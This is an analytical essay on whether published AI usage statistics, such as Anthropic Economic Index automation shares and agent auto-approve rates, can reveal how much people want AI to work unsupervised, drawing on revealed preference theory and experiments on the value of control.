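# What revealed delegation choices can and cannot show about demand for AI autonomy

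## What usage records count as delegation

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task to carry out, with more or less human involvement. Since early 2025, AI companies have published statistics on how their customers do this. Much of the public evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells access to them. The most discussed figure is the automation share, the share of recorded conversations in which someone asks the AI to complete a task with little or no further input. Anthropic calls most of the rest "augmentation". Some commentators take a low automation share as a sign that people want to stay in control, and some take a rising share as a sign of demand for AI that works unsupervised.

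Two reports in the same series support opposite but accurate summaries because they describe different kinds of use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025, put 77% of business use in the automation category, which supports the summary that businesses mainly automate. That figure describes requests sent to Claude by companies' software. Four months later, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that augmentation had overtaken automation, 52% to 45%, among people typing into Anthropic's chat site, which supports the summary that most use still keeps a human involved.

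On the index's public web page, Anthropic explains the split between augmenting and automating as a matter of whether users "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". Appel and colleagues likewise report "notably different preferences" between countries after adjusting for the tasks people bring. Both infer these preferences from usage records. But a person may stay involved because the model keeps failing at the task, because the product asks for confirmation by default, because an employer requires a signature, or because they like deciding for themselves, and the usage record can look the same in each case.

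### How the records are made

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) was the first report, and later ones followed its method. Its automation figures come from a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, during one week of December 2024, all from free and individual paid accounts. A program called Clio used Claude to read and label the conversations, and gave the researchers only aggregate counts. The labels included the occupational task that the conversation most resembled, from a US government list of nearly 20,000, and one of five types of interaction.

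Two of the five types count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and takes the result with minimal back-and-forth; the researchers' example is a request to format a technical document. In a feedback loop, the user keeps reporting results, such as an error from a script, and Claude tries again. The other three types count as augmentation. Task iteration means working on a draft together, learning means asking for an explanation, and validation means asking Claude to check one's own work. The first report found 43% automation and 57% augmentation.

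The boundary between automation and augmentation is less firm than it looks from those two numbers. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration, which counts as augmentation, with a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then wants some concrete metrics in it. It is hard to see any other difference between the two examples.

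Augmentation also differs from supervised use, in which a human reviews, corrects or approves the AI's work before it takes effect. Asking how neural networks work counts as "learning", a type of augmentation, but it gives the user no work to supervise. A population that asked Claude many such questions would have a low automation share regardless of how its members felt about control.

Usage records can also make closely supervised work look like delegation. If a user asks for an email, reads it twice, changes the last line outside the chat and sends it, the record shows only a directive conversation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe whether people check facts, paste code straight into a project or treat an answer as loose inspiration, and they suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than their figure. A chat transcript cannot establish full delegation,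 in which no human checks the work between the request and its effect.

The researchers reviewed 150 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and judged that Claude had picked the best of the five labels in 90.7% of them. Some errors, such as marking a directive conversation as a feedback loop, would keep the conversation in the same group and leave the automation share unchanged, but others would change it. The share also counts each conversation once, so a ten-second translation weighs as much as an afternoon spent on a business plan.

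### Chat, API and coding agent

The reports draw on three kinds of traffic, from chat, the API and agents. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A company that builds Claude into its invoicing software uses the API, and its staff may never open a chat window. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests the model writes to do things like run a test or open a file. The surrounding software executes each request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can go through many such steps on one human instruction.

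These sources record different units. A chat record is a conversation. Anthropic receives API requests with nothing linking them to earlier ones, so an API record is a single prompt with its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic attributes part of the difference between chat and API figures to this mismatch in units. The classifier would receive a long collaborative session in a company's product one exchange at a time, and an exchange consisting of an instruction and a result will tend to look directive.

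Appel and colleagues describe typical API use as a business supplying context, Claude executing the task, and the result flowing "directly to end users or downstream systems". The 77% includes both destinations, even though an end user may read a drafted reply and throw it away, whereas a downstream system will usually just act on it.

The next table lists the headline shares. Two entries come from later reports, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, and the June report already mentioned. The June report uses the automation share mainly to compare survey respondents.

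| Report | Data from | Chat automation share | API automation share | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues, February 2025 | December 2024 | 43% (later restated as 41%) | not covered | First report |
| Appel and colleagues, September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% (45% with the older classifier) | 77% | New classifier; API added |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | about 75% | New classifier |
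| Anthropic, March 2026 | February 2026 | Augmentation up slightly | "Decreased sharply" | Claude Code now a large share of API sample |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Used per survey respondent, across chat and agents | No headline figure | Continuous sampling replaces one-week samples |

In the chat column, automation appears to rise and then partly fall back, and Anthropic has described it that way. In January 2026 it said the underlying trend was still towards automation, but that the August figure had overstated its speed. That may be right, but the classifier changed at each step. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older model, the automation share was four points lower, at 45%. The fall Anthropic then reported for November was also four points, and it too coincided with a new classifier. Anthropic notes the change and calls such effects modest,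 which is probably true for most of its findings. That is less reassuring on whether automation made up more or less than 50% of use on the chat site, which was the subject of the headlines.

The share of directive conversations fell from 39% to 32% between August and November, a larger change than in the total, which suggests a real shift. Anthropic reports that the change was broad-based across occupations. That would count against a change in the mix of tasks as the explanation, but a classifier that had become slightly less likely to label conversations "directive" would also produce a broad-based fall.

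In the API entry for March 2026, Anthropic reports a sharp drop in automation but only a slight rise in augmentation. If both descriptions hold, a good part of the traffic must have ended up in neither category. In August 2025, 11% already fell outside both. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample, and it breaks a coding job into small calls that each get their own task label. Anthropic also says that coding was moving from chat to more automated workflows during this period. The measured automation share of the API may therefore have fallen partly because an agent was doing more of the work, in pieces that no longer looked like delegated tasks. This is a conjecture, but it fits the timing, and if it is right, the fall is poor evidence that businesses had become less interested in delegation.

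### Automation share and autonomy

Autonomy is how much the AI decides for itself while doing a task. The early reports conflated it with the automation share. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues described the rise in directive conversations from 27% to 39% as users "entrusting Claude with more autonomy". In January 2026, Anthropic introduced a separate autonomy rating from 1 to 5. It gave the example of translating a paragraph into French, where the user delegates the entire task but leaves Claude very little to decide.

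The June 2026 figures support the example. In that report, Anthropic defines automated use with the request "translate this document", yet translation is among the outputs with the lowest autonomy, along with calculations and question-and-answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations rank high because whoever makes them has to choose among many acceptable versions. In the first report, web development was also a typical subject of task iteration. So a user who goes back and forth with Claude over a landing page will often count as augmenting, even while leaving Claude most of the design decisions. A user who pastes in a contract for translation counts as automating but leaves Claude almost nothing to decide.

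The two measures can also diverge for whole populations, so there is no fixed rule for converting one into the other. In November 2025, automation was far more common through the API than in chat, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between November and February, Anthropic found that augmentation in chat rose slightly and autonomy rose too. Across countries, however, the measures do move together. Where people use Claude more per head, Anthropic finds more augmentation and less autonomy.

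The automation share and average autonomy can move in opposite directions, which matters for anyone using the series to infer demand for unsupervised AI. If a million people started using Claude as a translation service, the automation share would go up and average autonomy would go down. A firm that moved its website work from a chat window to an agent could raise both. Anthropic finds higher autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for most kinds of output, even when the output is the same.

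The autonomy ratings also call for caution. Claude assigns them, and Anthropic says its new measures are directionally accurate but warns against treating any of them as exact. In its November data, requests to debug and develop software and requests for help with everyday personal life both averaged about 3.5. Either people give Claude equal freedom in both, or the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

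### What agents add to the record

Agent usage records can show something that chat transcripts don't, which is whether an agent needed the user's approval to act. A coding agent will often ask the user to confirm a tool call, but under an auto-approve setting it goes ahead without asking. The auto-approve rate is the share of sessions, or of actions, that run under such a setting. It doesn't measure how closely users supervise the agent, since a developer may turn confirmation off and still watch every line of output, or leave it on and press "yes" without reading.

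A second indicator is how long an agent runs between human inputs. This time increases when people trust the agent with bigger jobs, but also when the test suite is slow or the user is away. It decreases when the model gets faster, even if people delegate the same work.

Interruptions, when a user stops the agent partway through a task, are the closest these records come to direct evidence of oversight, because a user has to be paying attention to interrupt. But a low count could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the user has stopped watching, and a rising count could come from worse work by the agent or closer watching by the user.

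These indicators come closer to measuring full delegation than the automation share does, because an agent's tool call can change a file or send a message before any human has seen it. But they still describe behavior under whatever settings, skills and rules the user had.

### Another company's categories

OpenAI classifies its ChatGPT records differently. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) labelled about 1.1 million messages, sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, as Asking, Doing or Expressing. Asking means seeking information or advice. Doing means requesting an output that the model mostly creates, such as a draft or a piece of code. Expressing covers messages that seek neither. They classified 49% of the messages as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing. Among work-related messages, 56% were Doing.

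OpenAI's 40% and Anthropic's 43% measure different things. OpenAI's classifier labels a single message by what the user wants to get, using up to ten earlier messages as context, while Anthropic's labels a whole conversation by how the work went back and forth. The user who asks for concrete metrics in a marketing plan counts as Doing in OpenAI's scheme and as augmenting in Anthropic's. Only OpenAI's Asking and Anthropic's "learning" come close to matching. The customers also differ. Chatterji and colleagues put computer programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with roughly a third of work-related Claude conversations.

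The trends also differ. Chatterji and colleagues found that Asking grew faster than Doing, over a period that overlaps with the months in which Anthropic saw directive conversations increase. An analyst who saw only OpenAI's data might have concluded that people were turning to AI for advice and keeping the work for themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same three labels, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of Doing rose in Nigeria and stayed roughly level in the other three countries.

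## What a choice must satisfy to reveal a preference

Economists call inferring what people want from what they do "revealed preference". Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from goods, which nobody could measure reliably. Samuelson wanted to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" and base it on purchases, which anyone can observe.

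Samuelson's basic requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if you buy basket A when you could have afforded basket B, you never buy B when you can still afford A. Suppose someone has $10 to spend, and a coffee costs $2 and a sandwich $4. Three coffees and one sandwich cost $10, as do one coffee and two sandwiches, and they buy the three-coffee basket. A week later, they again have $10, but a coffee costs $1 and a sandwich $4.50, so the three-coffee basket costs $7.50 and the two-sandwich basket still costs $10. If they now buy the two-sandwich basket, they break the axiom, because no fixed preference for one basket over the other can explain both purchases.

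In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to longer chains (A over B and B over C, so never C over A). He proved that purchases obey this stronger version exactly when some well-behaved preference ordering could have produced them. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. In lecture notes on the theory, Isaac mentions that such tests test nothing when the budgets never overlap. If a household's spending grows fast enough, each year's basket would have been unaffordable the year before, so no purchase can contradict an earlier one. Delegation data come close to this case. Someone who hands a job to an agent in 2026 has not contradicted their 2024 decision to keep it, because they could not have bought that agent then.

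Samuelson's economist also knows prices and income, and so knows what the shopper passed over, whereas a usage record lists only what the user did. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls even Samuelson's scheme "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal", because researchers rarely see one person choosing from many different budgets. An experimenter can get around this by offering someone one pair of options after another, which nobody does for the users of a chat site. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which the experimenter can approximate that person's whole ranking as closely as she likes if she asks often enough.

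### Four conditions

Consistent choices alone reveal little about preferences. If a company locks its agent's settings so that an employee has to review every answer, her choices still satisfy the weak axiom. To infer a preference from them, an economist has to assume four more things, which I will call availability, authority, knowledge and stakes.

Availability means that the user knew of the alternative and could have chosen it. Someone who has never heard of the auto-approve setting, for example, has not turned it down. Authority means that the decision was her own, not one made by an employer or client or set by a product default.

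A choice reveals a preference only if the chooser knew what would follow from each option. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the philosopher Beck (2024) describes Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Someone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what she will choose to eat next. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information about the goods.

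The stakes condition requires that the person who chooses bear the consequences. If an assistant sends out an unchecked brief and only the lawyer is held responsible for it, the assistant's choice is poor evidence of how much an error matters.

### Sen's objections

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, accepted behavior as a major source of information about preferences but denied that it was the only one. Revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as only a formal representation of it. But if "she prefers supervising" means only "she supervises", it can't also be the reason she supervises. Commentators who say that people stay involved because they want control are claiming to give such a reason.

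Sen later added that a choice can depend on which other options are available. In an example from 1993, a dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the fruit basket, because taking the last one would be impolite, but takes an apple when there are two. These choices are sensible, but together they violate the weak axiom, since the guest could have had an apple or nothing both times.

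An agent's settings could produce the same pattern. Suppose an employee can either review an agent's work or let it run, and she reviews it because she doesn't want to be the person who picked the laxest setting. Her company then adds a third setting, under which the agent can also spend money. She now lets the agent run, because that has become the middle option. The usage record would show a move towards delegation, even though her opinion of the agent and her desire for control haven't changed.

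Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people may care about the process of choosing, including who chooses. A preference for control is one example. He adds that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A worker who sends an AI's draft unread, ten minutes before a deadline, has delegated fully without deciding that the draft was good enough.

### Choices mix wants with beliefs

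Manski's objection is probably the more serious one for AI, because people often don't know how good the AI's work will be. He illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence of a preference for fairness.

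Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own payoff, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, they differ in how likely they think the responder is to accept a given offer. With $100 to divide, the selfish proposers offer $25, $50 and $50, and the fair-minded ones offer $50, $50 and about $67. Four of the six offer $50, including two selfish ones who expect lower offers to be rejected too often. An observer who sees only a $50 offer can't tell whether the proposer is selfish or fair-minded.

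A wrong assumption about beliefs can also produce a wrong conclusion about wants. Manski showed this with a simple model of schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all. An analyst who assumes that users know how accurate Claude is at each task could make a similar mistake. Users who thought Claude equally error-prone at every task would check easy and hard work alike, and they would seem to the analyst to enjoy checking.

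*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes the general problem for a person who weighs outcomes by their probability and faces two possible states of the world, such as "the AI's answer is right" and "the AI's answer is wrong". Whatever belief an observer attributes to this person, some set of values will fit the same choices, because the choices depend only on probability multiplied by value. A user who puts the chance of an error at 10% and its cost at $100 expects to lose $10, and so does a user who puts them at 20% and $50. If their values for a correct answer also differ in a way that offsets their different probabilities, the two users will always make the same choices.

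*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives two ways to identify people's beliefs. A researcher can assume that people value each outcome the same in every state, which the paper calls conceptually awkward, or can collect data that go well beyond ordinary choices. Manski recommends asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. For delegation, that would mean asking users, before they see an answer, how likely they think it is to be right.

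An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that, in a model of decisions repeated over time, observed choice probabilities are enough to recover both preferences and expectations, even mistaken expectations. They apply the method to women's participation in paid work, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which surveys the same American families over many years. Their result relies on the structure of the model and on knowing each person's situation when they chose. Anthropic's published shares are based on counts of conversations and don't follow individuals, so an outsider couldn't apply the method to them, though Anthropic itself might be able to use it.

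### The economist's reply

Many economists would answer that they want to predict behavior and don't need to know what lies behind it. In a passage that Beck quotes, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the task as fitting a utility function to people's choices from some sets of options, then using it to infer what they would choose from others. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, argues that newer methods provide a powerful test of rationality and tight bounds on how demand will respond. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends treating preferences in economics as patterns of choice, partly because economists then needn't rely on disputed psychology.

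This reply has some merit for usage data. If a team let its coding agent run unattended on 30% of tasks last month and nothing important has changed, 30% is a sensible forecast for next month, whatever the team's reasons were.

Beck's answer relies on an example of Thoma's. A woman prefers the taste of coffee but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. An observer who sees her only on quiet days will record a steady preference for coffee and wrongly predict her choice on the day of the meeting. Thoma would include in each option's description any feature that would change the woman's choice if she believed it was present. Beck objects that nobody can identify those features without knowing what motivates her.

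Beck's argument seems stronger for delegation, because models, prices and company rules keep changing. To say that people want control is to predict that they will keep supervising models when the models improve. Past patterns alone are least reliable for predicting what people will do when conditions change.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from a low share runs as follows, with the condition each premise needs in brackets.

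1. In most recorded uses, people stay involved instead of handing over the whole task. (A record that distinguishes supervised use from full delegation.)
2. They knew they could hand it over, and they really could have. (Availability.)
3. They settled their own level of involvement. (Authority.)
4. They knew how the work would turn out with and without them. (Knowledge.)
5. The gains and losses from the result fell on them. (Stakes.)
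6. The AI alone would have done the work as well, as cheaply and as safely. (Equal outcomes, which none of the four conditions supplies.)
7. Therefore they stayed involved because they want control.

Without the premise that supervised and unsupervised AI produce equal outcomes, the remaining premises show only that people prefer supervised AI to unsupervised AI as both now exist. That preference is real and useful to know about, but it is between two packages, each combining a level of supervision with the outcomes it produces. A person who reviews contracts because the AI gets one in ten wrong may only want fewer wrong contracts. To conclude that they want control for its own sake, one has to show that they would keep reviewing even if it improved nothing.

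The argument from a rising share compares two dates, so each condition must hold at both, and several things must stay the same between them.

1. The share of whole tasks that people hand over went up. (The same measurement at both dates.)
2. The same kinds of people brought the same kinds of tasks. (No composition effect.)
3. They had the same options and knew about them. (Availability.)
4. They made the change themselves. (Authority.)
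5. The AI's work was no better than before, and they did not think it was. (Knowledge, with quality unchanged.)
6. An error would have cost them as much as before, and so would reviewing. (Stakes, with costs unchanged.)
7. People who hand over a whole task want the AI to decide more for itself. (A link between delegation and autonomy.)
8. Therefore people have come to want autonomy.

The premise that quality stayed the same is very hard to believe for any period since 2024. Delegation and autonomy are not linked for tasks such as translation.

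If the measurement and the mix of tasks and users stayed the same, a rising share of unsupervised work is fair evidence that people will take more of it once it is good enough or cheap enough. This is a weaker conclusion than that demand for autonomy has risen. Demand for autonomy means how much unsupervised work people would take at each price, quality and level of risk, and it may not have changed, because the rising share could be due entirely to a change in quality or price.

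### A rule for delegating

A small model shows how several different causes can produce the same choice. A person has an AI's work in front of them and can either use it unreviewed, which is full delegation, or review it first. The model has these quantities:

- c is what reviewing costs them, in time and trouble.
- p is the probability that the work is right unreviewed, and q is the probability that it is right after review.
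- V is what correct work is worth to them.
- H is the harm an error does to everyone it affects, and λ is the fraction of that harm that the chooser bears.
- θ is what control itself is worth to them. It is negative for someone who would rather not decide.

Full delegation is worth pV − (1 − p)λH to the chooser, and supervised use is worth qV − (1 − q)λH − c + θ. So they delegate when

pV − (1 − p)λH > qV − (1 − q)λH − c + θ,

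which rearranges to

c > θ + (q − p)(V + λH).

The term (q − p) is the probability that review turns wrong work into right work. When it does, the chooser gains V and avoids λH. They therefore delegate when reviewing costs more than its expected benefit plus the value they place on control. The rule assumes that people care only about average outcomes, so someone who dreads a rare disaster would supervise more than the rule predicts. It also leaves out defaults, which add a switching cost to whichever option the product doesn't start with.

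Let reviewing cost $10, correct work be worth $50, and the chooser's part of the harm be $100. The work is right 90% of the time unreviewed and 98% of the time reviewed, and control is worth nothing either way. The right-hand side is 0.08 × $150 = $12, which is more than $10, so this person supervises. They do so with no preference for control at all. Three separate changes would each make them delegate:

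| Change | Cost of review | θ + (q − p)(V + λH) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $12.00 | Supervise |
| p rises to 0.93 | $10 | $7.50 | Delegate |
| λH falls to $50 | $10 | $8.00 | Delegate |
| θ falls to −$3 | $10 | $9.00 | Delegate |

The rise in p could come from a better model, and the fall in λH from an employer who starts to absorb more of the losses. Only the fall in θ is a change in how the person feels about control. Even a complete record of every time a human checked the work would show the same switch from supervised use to full delegation in all three cases.

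The choice depends on what the person believes p and q to be. If p is still 0.90 but the person thinks it has risen to 0.93, they will delegate and be $2 worse off on average, and the record will show the same switch.

The stakes condition matters too. Suppose H is $200 and the chooser's share falls from a half to a quarter, which is one way for λH to fall to $50. The chooser now delegates. If they counted the whole harm, though, reviewing would be worth 0.08 × $250 = $20, twice what it costs. Their choice reveals how they weigh their own losses, but most of the losses now fall on other people.

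Choices can still put limits on θ if we know the other values. A person who supervises at the starting values must have a θ of at least −$2. If the same person delegates once p has risen to 0.93, their θ must be below $2.50. Choosing to supervise implies a higher minimum for θ when reviewing improves results less. With p at 0.97, reviewing is worth only $1.50 in better results, so a person who knows this and still pays $10 to review must value control at $8.50 or more. If an experimenter makes q equal to p, the amount people will still pay to stay involved measures θ alone.

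## Measuring the wish to stay in control

Economists have run experiments to measure how much people value control itself, apart from its effect on results. These experiments have mostly studied people who hand a decision to another person, not to a machine.

### Pricing a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used two stages to put a price on the right to decide. In the first, they paired participants, one as principal and one as agent. One of the two would choose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal started with the right to choose. She wrote down her own plan and the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the choice. If the agent's effort met that minimum, the agent's plan went ahead; otherwise, hers did.

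The person delegating had no reason to misstate the minimum effort she required from the agent. If she set it too high, she could be left with her own plan when she preferred the agent's. If she set it too low, she could end up with a plan she liked less than her own. At her true minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over were equally good to her. She also didn't have to guess how hard the agent would work, because the agent would decide only if the agent's effort met her minimum. This avoids Manski's problem of wants being mixed up with beliefs.

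At that point, each plan amounts to a lottery with known chances of known payoffs. In the second stage, the researchers offered the same person those lotteries as plain gambles, with no project or agent, and found the smallest sure sum she would take in place of each. If she cared only about money, the two sums should match, since she had just treated the plans as equally good. If she instead values the gamble from handing over at $23 and the gamble from keeping control at $20, then she had wanted an extra $3 to give up the decision. That $3 is the value she places on deciding, which is θ in the delegation rule.

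Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of principals put a positive value on the decision right itself. But the method depends on people setting their minimum carefully. Someone who asks for a lot out of habit, as people might when haggling, would appear to value the decision right even if they didn't.

### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler test. Their 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, each had a partner and took a quiz of logic questions. Before the quiz, 86 of them saw each of their own and their partner's questions for 15 seconds and stated the chance that the person assigned the question would get it right. Each then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she later got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if her partner got one of theirs right. When choosing,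 she saw only the two probabilities she had stated.

People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. These participants were overconfident, so by their own stated probabilities they should have bet on themselves in 56.3% of choices. They did so in 59.9%. Owens and colleagues attributed about a third of the excess over 50% to a preference for control and the rest to overconfidence. In the final version of *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), the gap between the predicted and actual rates was wider, at 56.4% against 64.9%.

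According to the 2012 version, participants mostly chose the worse bet when the two probabilities were close. When the gap was within ten points, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, against a predicted 53.8%. When it was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet.

Most people's choices fit a simple rule of betting on themselves unless their partner's chances were better by more than some fixed amount. That amount averaged 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how one treats people who never knowingly took a worse bet. On a $20 prize, this is worth $0.62 to $1.19, or 8% to 15% of what the average bet earned. But people differed in whether they valued control. Under the stricter count, 45 of the 69 people who followed such a rule are counted as placing no premium on control, while 18 accepted worse odds to keep it and six accepted worse odds to give it up.

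The estimate may be too low. Picking the worse bet is awkward when your own probabilities are on the screen, and a separate group of 22 people who saw the questions but stated no probabilities bet on themselves more often (64.9%). The estimate could also be too high if people avoid betting on a partner because they know little about him. The researchers tested this by giving some participants more information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz. The overall gap in that group nearly vanished, but the average premium per person rose. The group had only 26 people, so I don't think either result settles much.

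A premium of this size would change whether people delegate only when they are close to undecided. In the earlier worked example, reviewed work was worth $47 on average before the cost of reviewing, so 8% to 15% of that is roughly $4 to $7. If the AI's accuracy rose from 90% to 93%, someone with no preference for control would stop reviewing, but someone who valued control at $4 would continue. At 97%, even someone who valued it at $7 would delegate. Applying a percentage from a student quiz to office work is a stretch, but if the figure is about right, a preference for control would delay full delegation without preventing it.

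### When the other party is an algorithm

People might not pay the same to keep a decision from software as to keep it from another person. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) in which people preferred that others not affect their payoff. If that dislike of interference explains the premium, it may shrink when no other person is involved. The paper also offers another explanation, that people want to be the author of the result, and they could still want that when the alternative is a machine.

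The best-known experiments with machines study algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) contrast this with research in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. They suggest that much of the difference comes from the task, since people rely on algorithms less for matters they see as subjective.

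Aversion to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake is weak evidence of a preference for control, because people may wrongly believe that the algorithm will do worse than they would. In the delegation rule, that belief lowers p without raising θ.

*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes a later, more telling experiment by the same three researchers. People were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could have some small effect on the prediction. A small adjustment can't add much accuracy or rescue a forecast that is badly wrong, so it is hard to explain people's greater willingness by what they expected to gain from adjusting. A wish to have some say seems the more natural explanation.

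If people feel the same way about agents, a small say might be enough to make them comfortable handing over nearly everything. Users may satisfy a wish for control either by changing one line of a report or by rethinking its whole argument, but changing one line involves little supervision.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play a version of chess with an AI partner, in which one partner names the type of piece to move and the other picks the move. The human chose a role at every turn, which gave more than 1,100 decisions to stay or switch. Players mostly stayed in the role they had. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control, and that their choice of role depended on how good they thought the AI was, how hard each part was, and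 how much they wanted to steer the game.

People think about control when their partner is an AI, and they can feel in control while the AI makes the move. But both roles in the chess games involved giving something up, neither role cost the players money, and the players didn't know how strong their partner was. The games therefore don't show whether the 8% to 15% premium carries over to AI, and I would treat that as an open question.

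### Asking people directly

A survey can cover far more kinds of task than a laboratory experiment. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and each person judged one scenario from each area. For the main question, people imagined that an AI could handle the whole task and said how much of it they would want to hand over.

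Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of cases and "none" in 16.0%. In the rest, they chose "a little", "a moderate amount" or "a lot". Answers varied a good deal by area. For communication, 25.3% wanted the AI to do everything. For mental health and emotional support, 10.0% wanted it to do everything and 31.8% wanted it to do nothing.

The question partly holds capability fixed, because respondents have to imagine an AI that can do the whole task, but it doesn't specify how well the AI would do it. Respondents seem to have made their own assumptions about this, since trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much they wanted to hand over. The next table gives the associations on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), adjusted for the other factors and for respondents' backgrounds.

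| Factor | Change in desired automation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent, per point | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to lead when working with a human, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy, per point | No clear association |
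| Collaboration thought necessary, per point | No clear association |

Someone who trusts the AI completely wants about 1.9 points more automation than someone who doesn't trust it at all. Someone who is extremely worried about fulfillment wants only about 0.3 points less than someone who isn't worried. This fits the view that beliefs about quality matter more than the value of doing things yourself, but doesn't prove it, because people gave all these answers together and a general liking for AI could influence several of them. Fulfillment is also only part of what a preference for control might include, since someone may not enjoy choosing a pension fund and still want to be the one who chooses it.

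Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least some AI involvement to describe how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often favor "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human still makes the important decisions. One respondent wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming". In 25.6% of usable answers, people asked the AI both to carry out the task and to assist or work alongside them.

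However, only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit right to review, approve or override what the AI did. This figure may understate the wish for oversight, since the question didn't mention oversight and people may assume they can say no. Even so, it is weak evidence that people want final authority. The answers give much more support to the broader finding that many people want help with a task rather than simply to be rid of it.

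For paid work, Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues (2025) of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. That gap could reflect a preference for control, but it could also arise because workers know things about their work that the experts don't, or because they fear losing their jobs.

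Respondents did not have to give up anything for any of these answers. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task, and the median answer was $10 for a single use. The largest was $200,000, but nobody had to pay the amount they named. These amounts also measure what people would pay for automation rather than for control.

### What people say and what the records show

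Anthropic (2025) found that professionals' descriptions of their AI use differed from usage records. It used an interviewing program built on Claude to question 1,250 professionals, recruited through crowdwork platforms, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. Records of Claude conversations at the time showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

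Anthropic lists several possible explanations. The interviewees may differ from the people in the usage data, or may use other companies' AI for some of their tasks. Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make their conversations look more automated than their work is. Or people may describe their use inaccurately, perhaps because it feels more collaborative to them than it looks in the conversations.

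The two sets of figures also measure different things. Each interviewee gave one answer about AI's main role, whereas the usage data are counts of conversations. If every interviewee used AI for augmentation in 55% of conversations and for automation in 45%, all of them could truthfully say they mainly used it for augmentation. Social pressure may also have affected their answers. In the general sample of 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and "I work with it" is probably easier to admit than "it does the work".

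In the interviews, all 125 creative professionals said they wanted to remain in control of what they made. Many also acknowledged moments when the AI had driven the creative decisions, and one artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". They may have wanted control less than they said, or wanted it but given it up for speed. Usage records alone would not show that these people felt any conflict.

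In a survey it reported in June 2026, Anthropic asked a more open question about what people hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half of respondents hoped for some form of augmentation, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, so at least some hoped for both. About a third wanted the economic gains to be widely shared.

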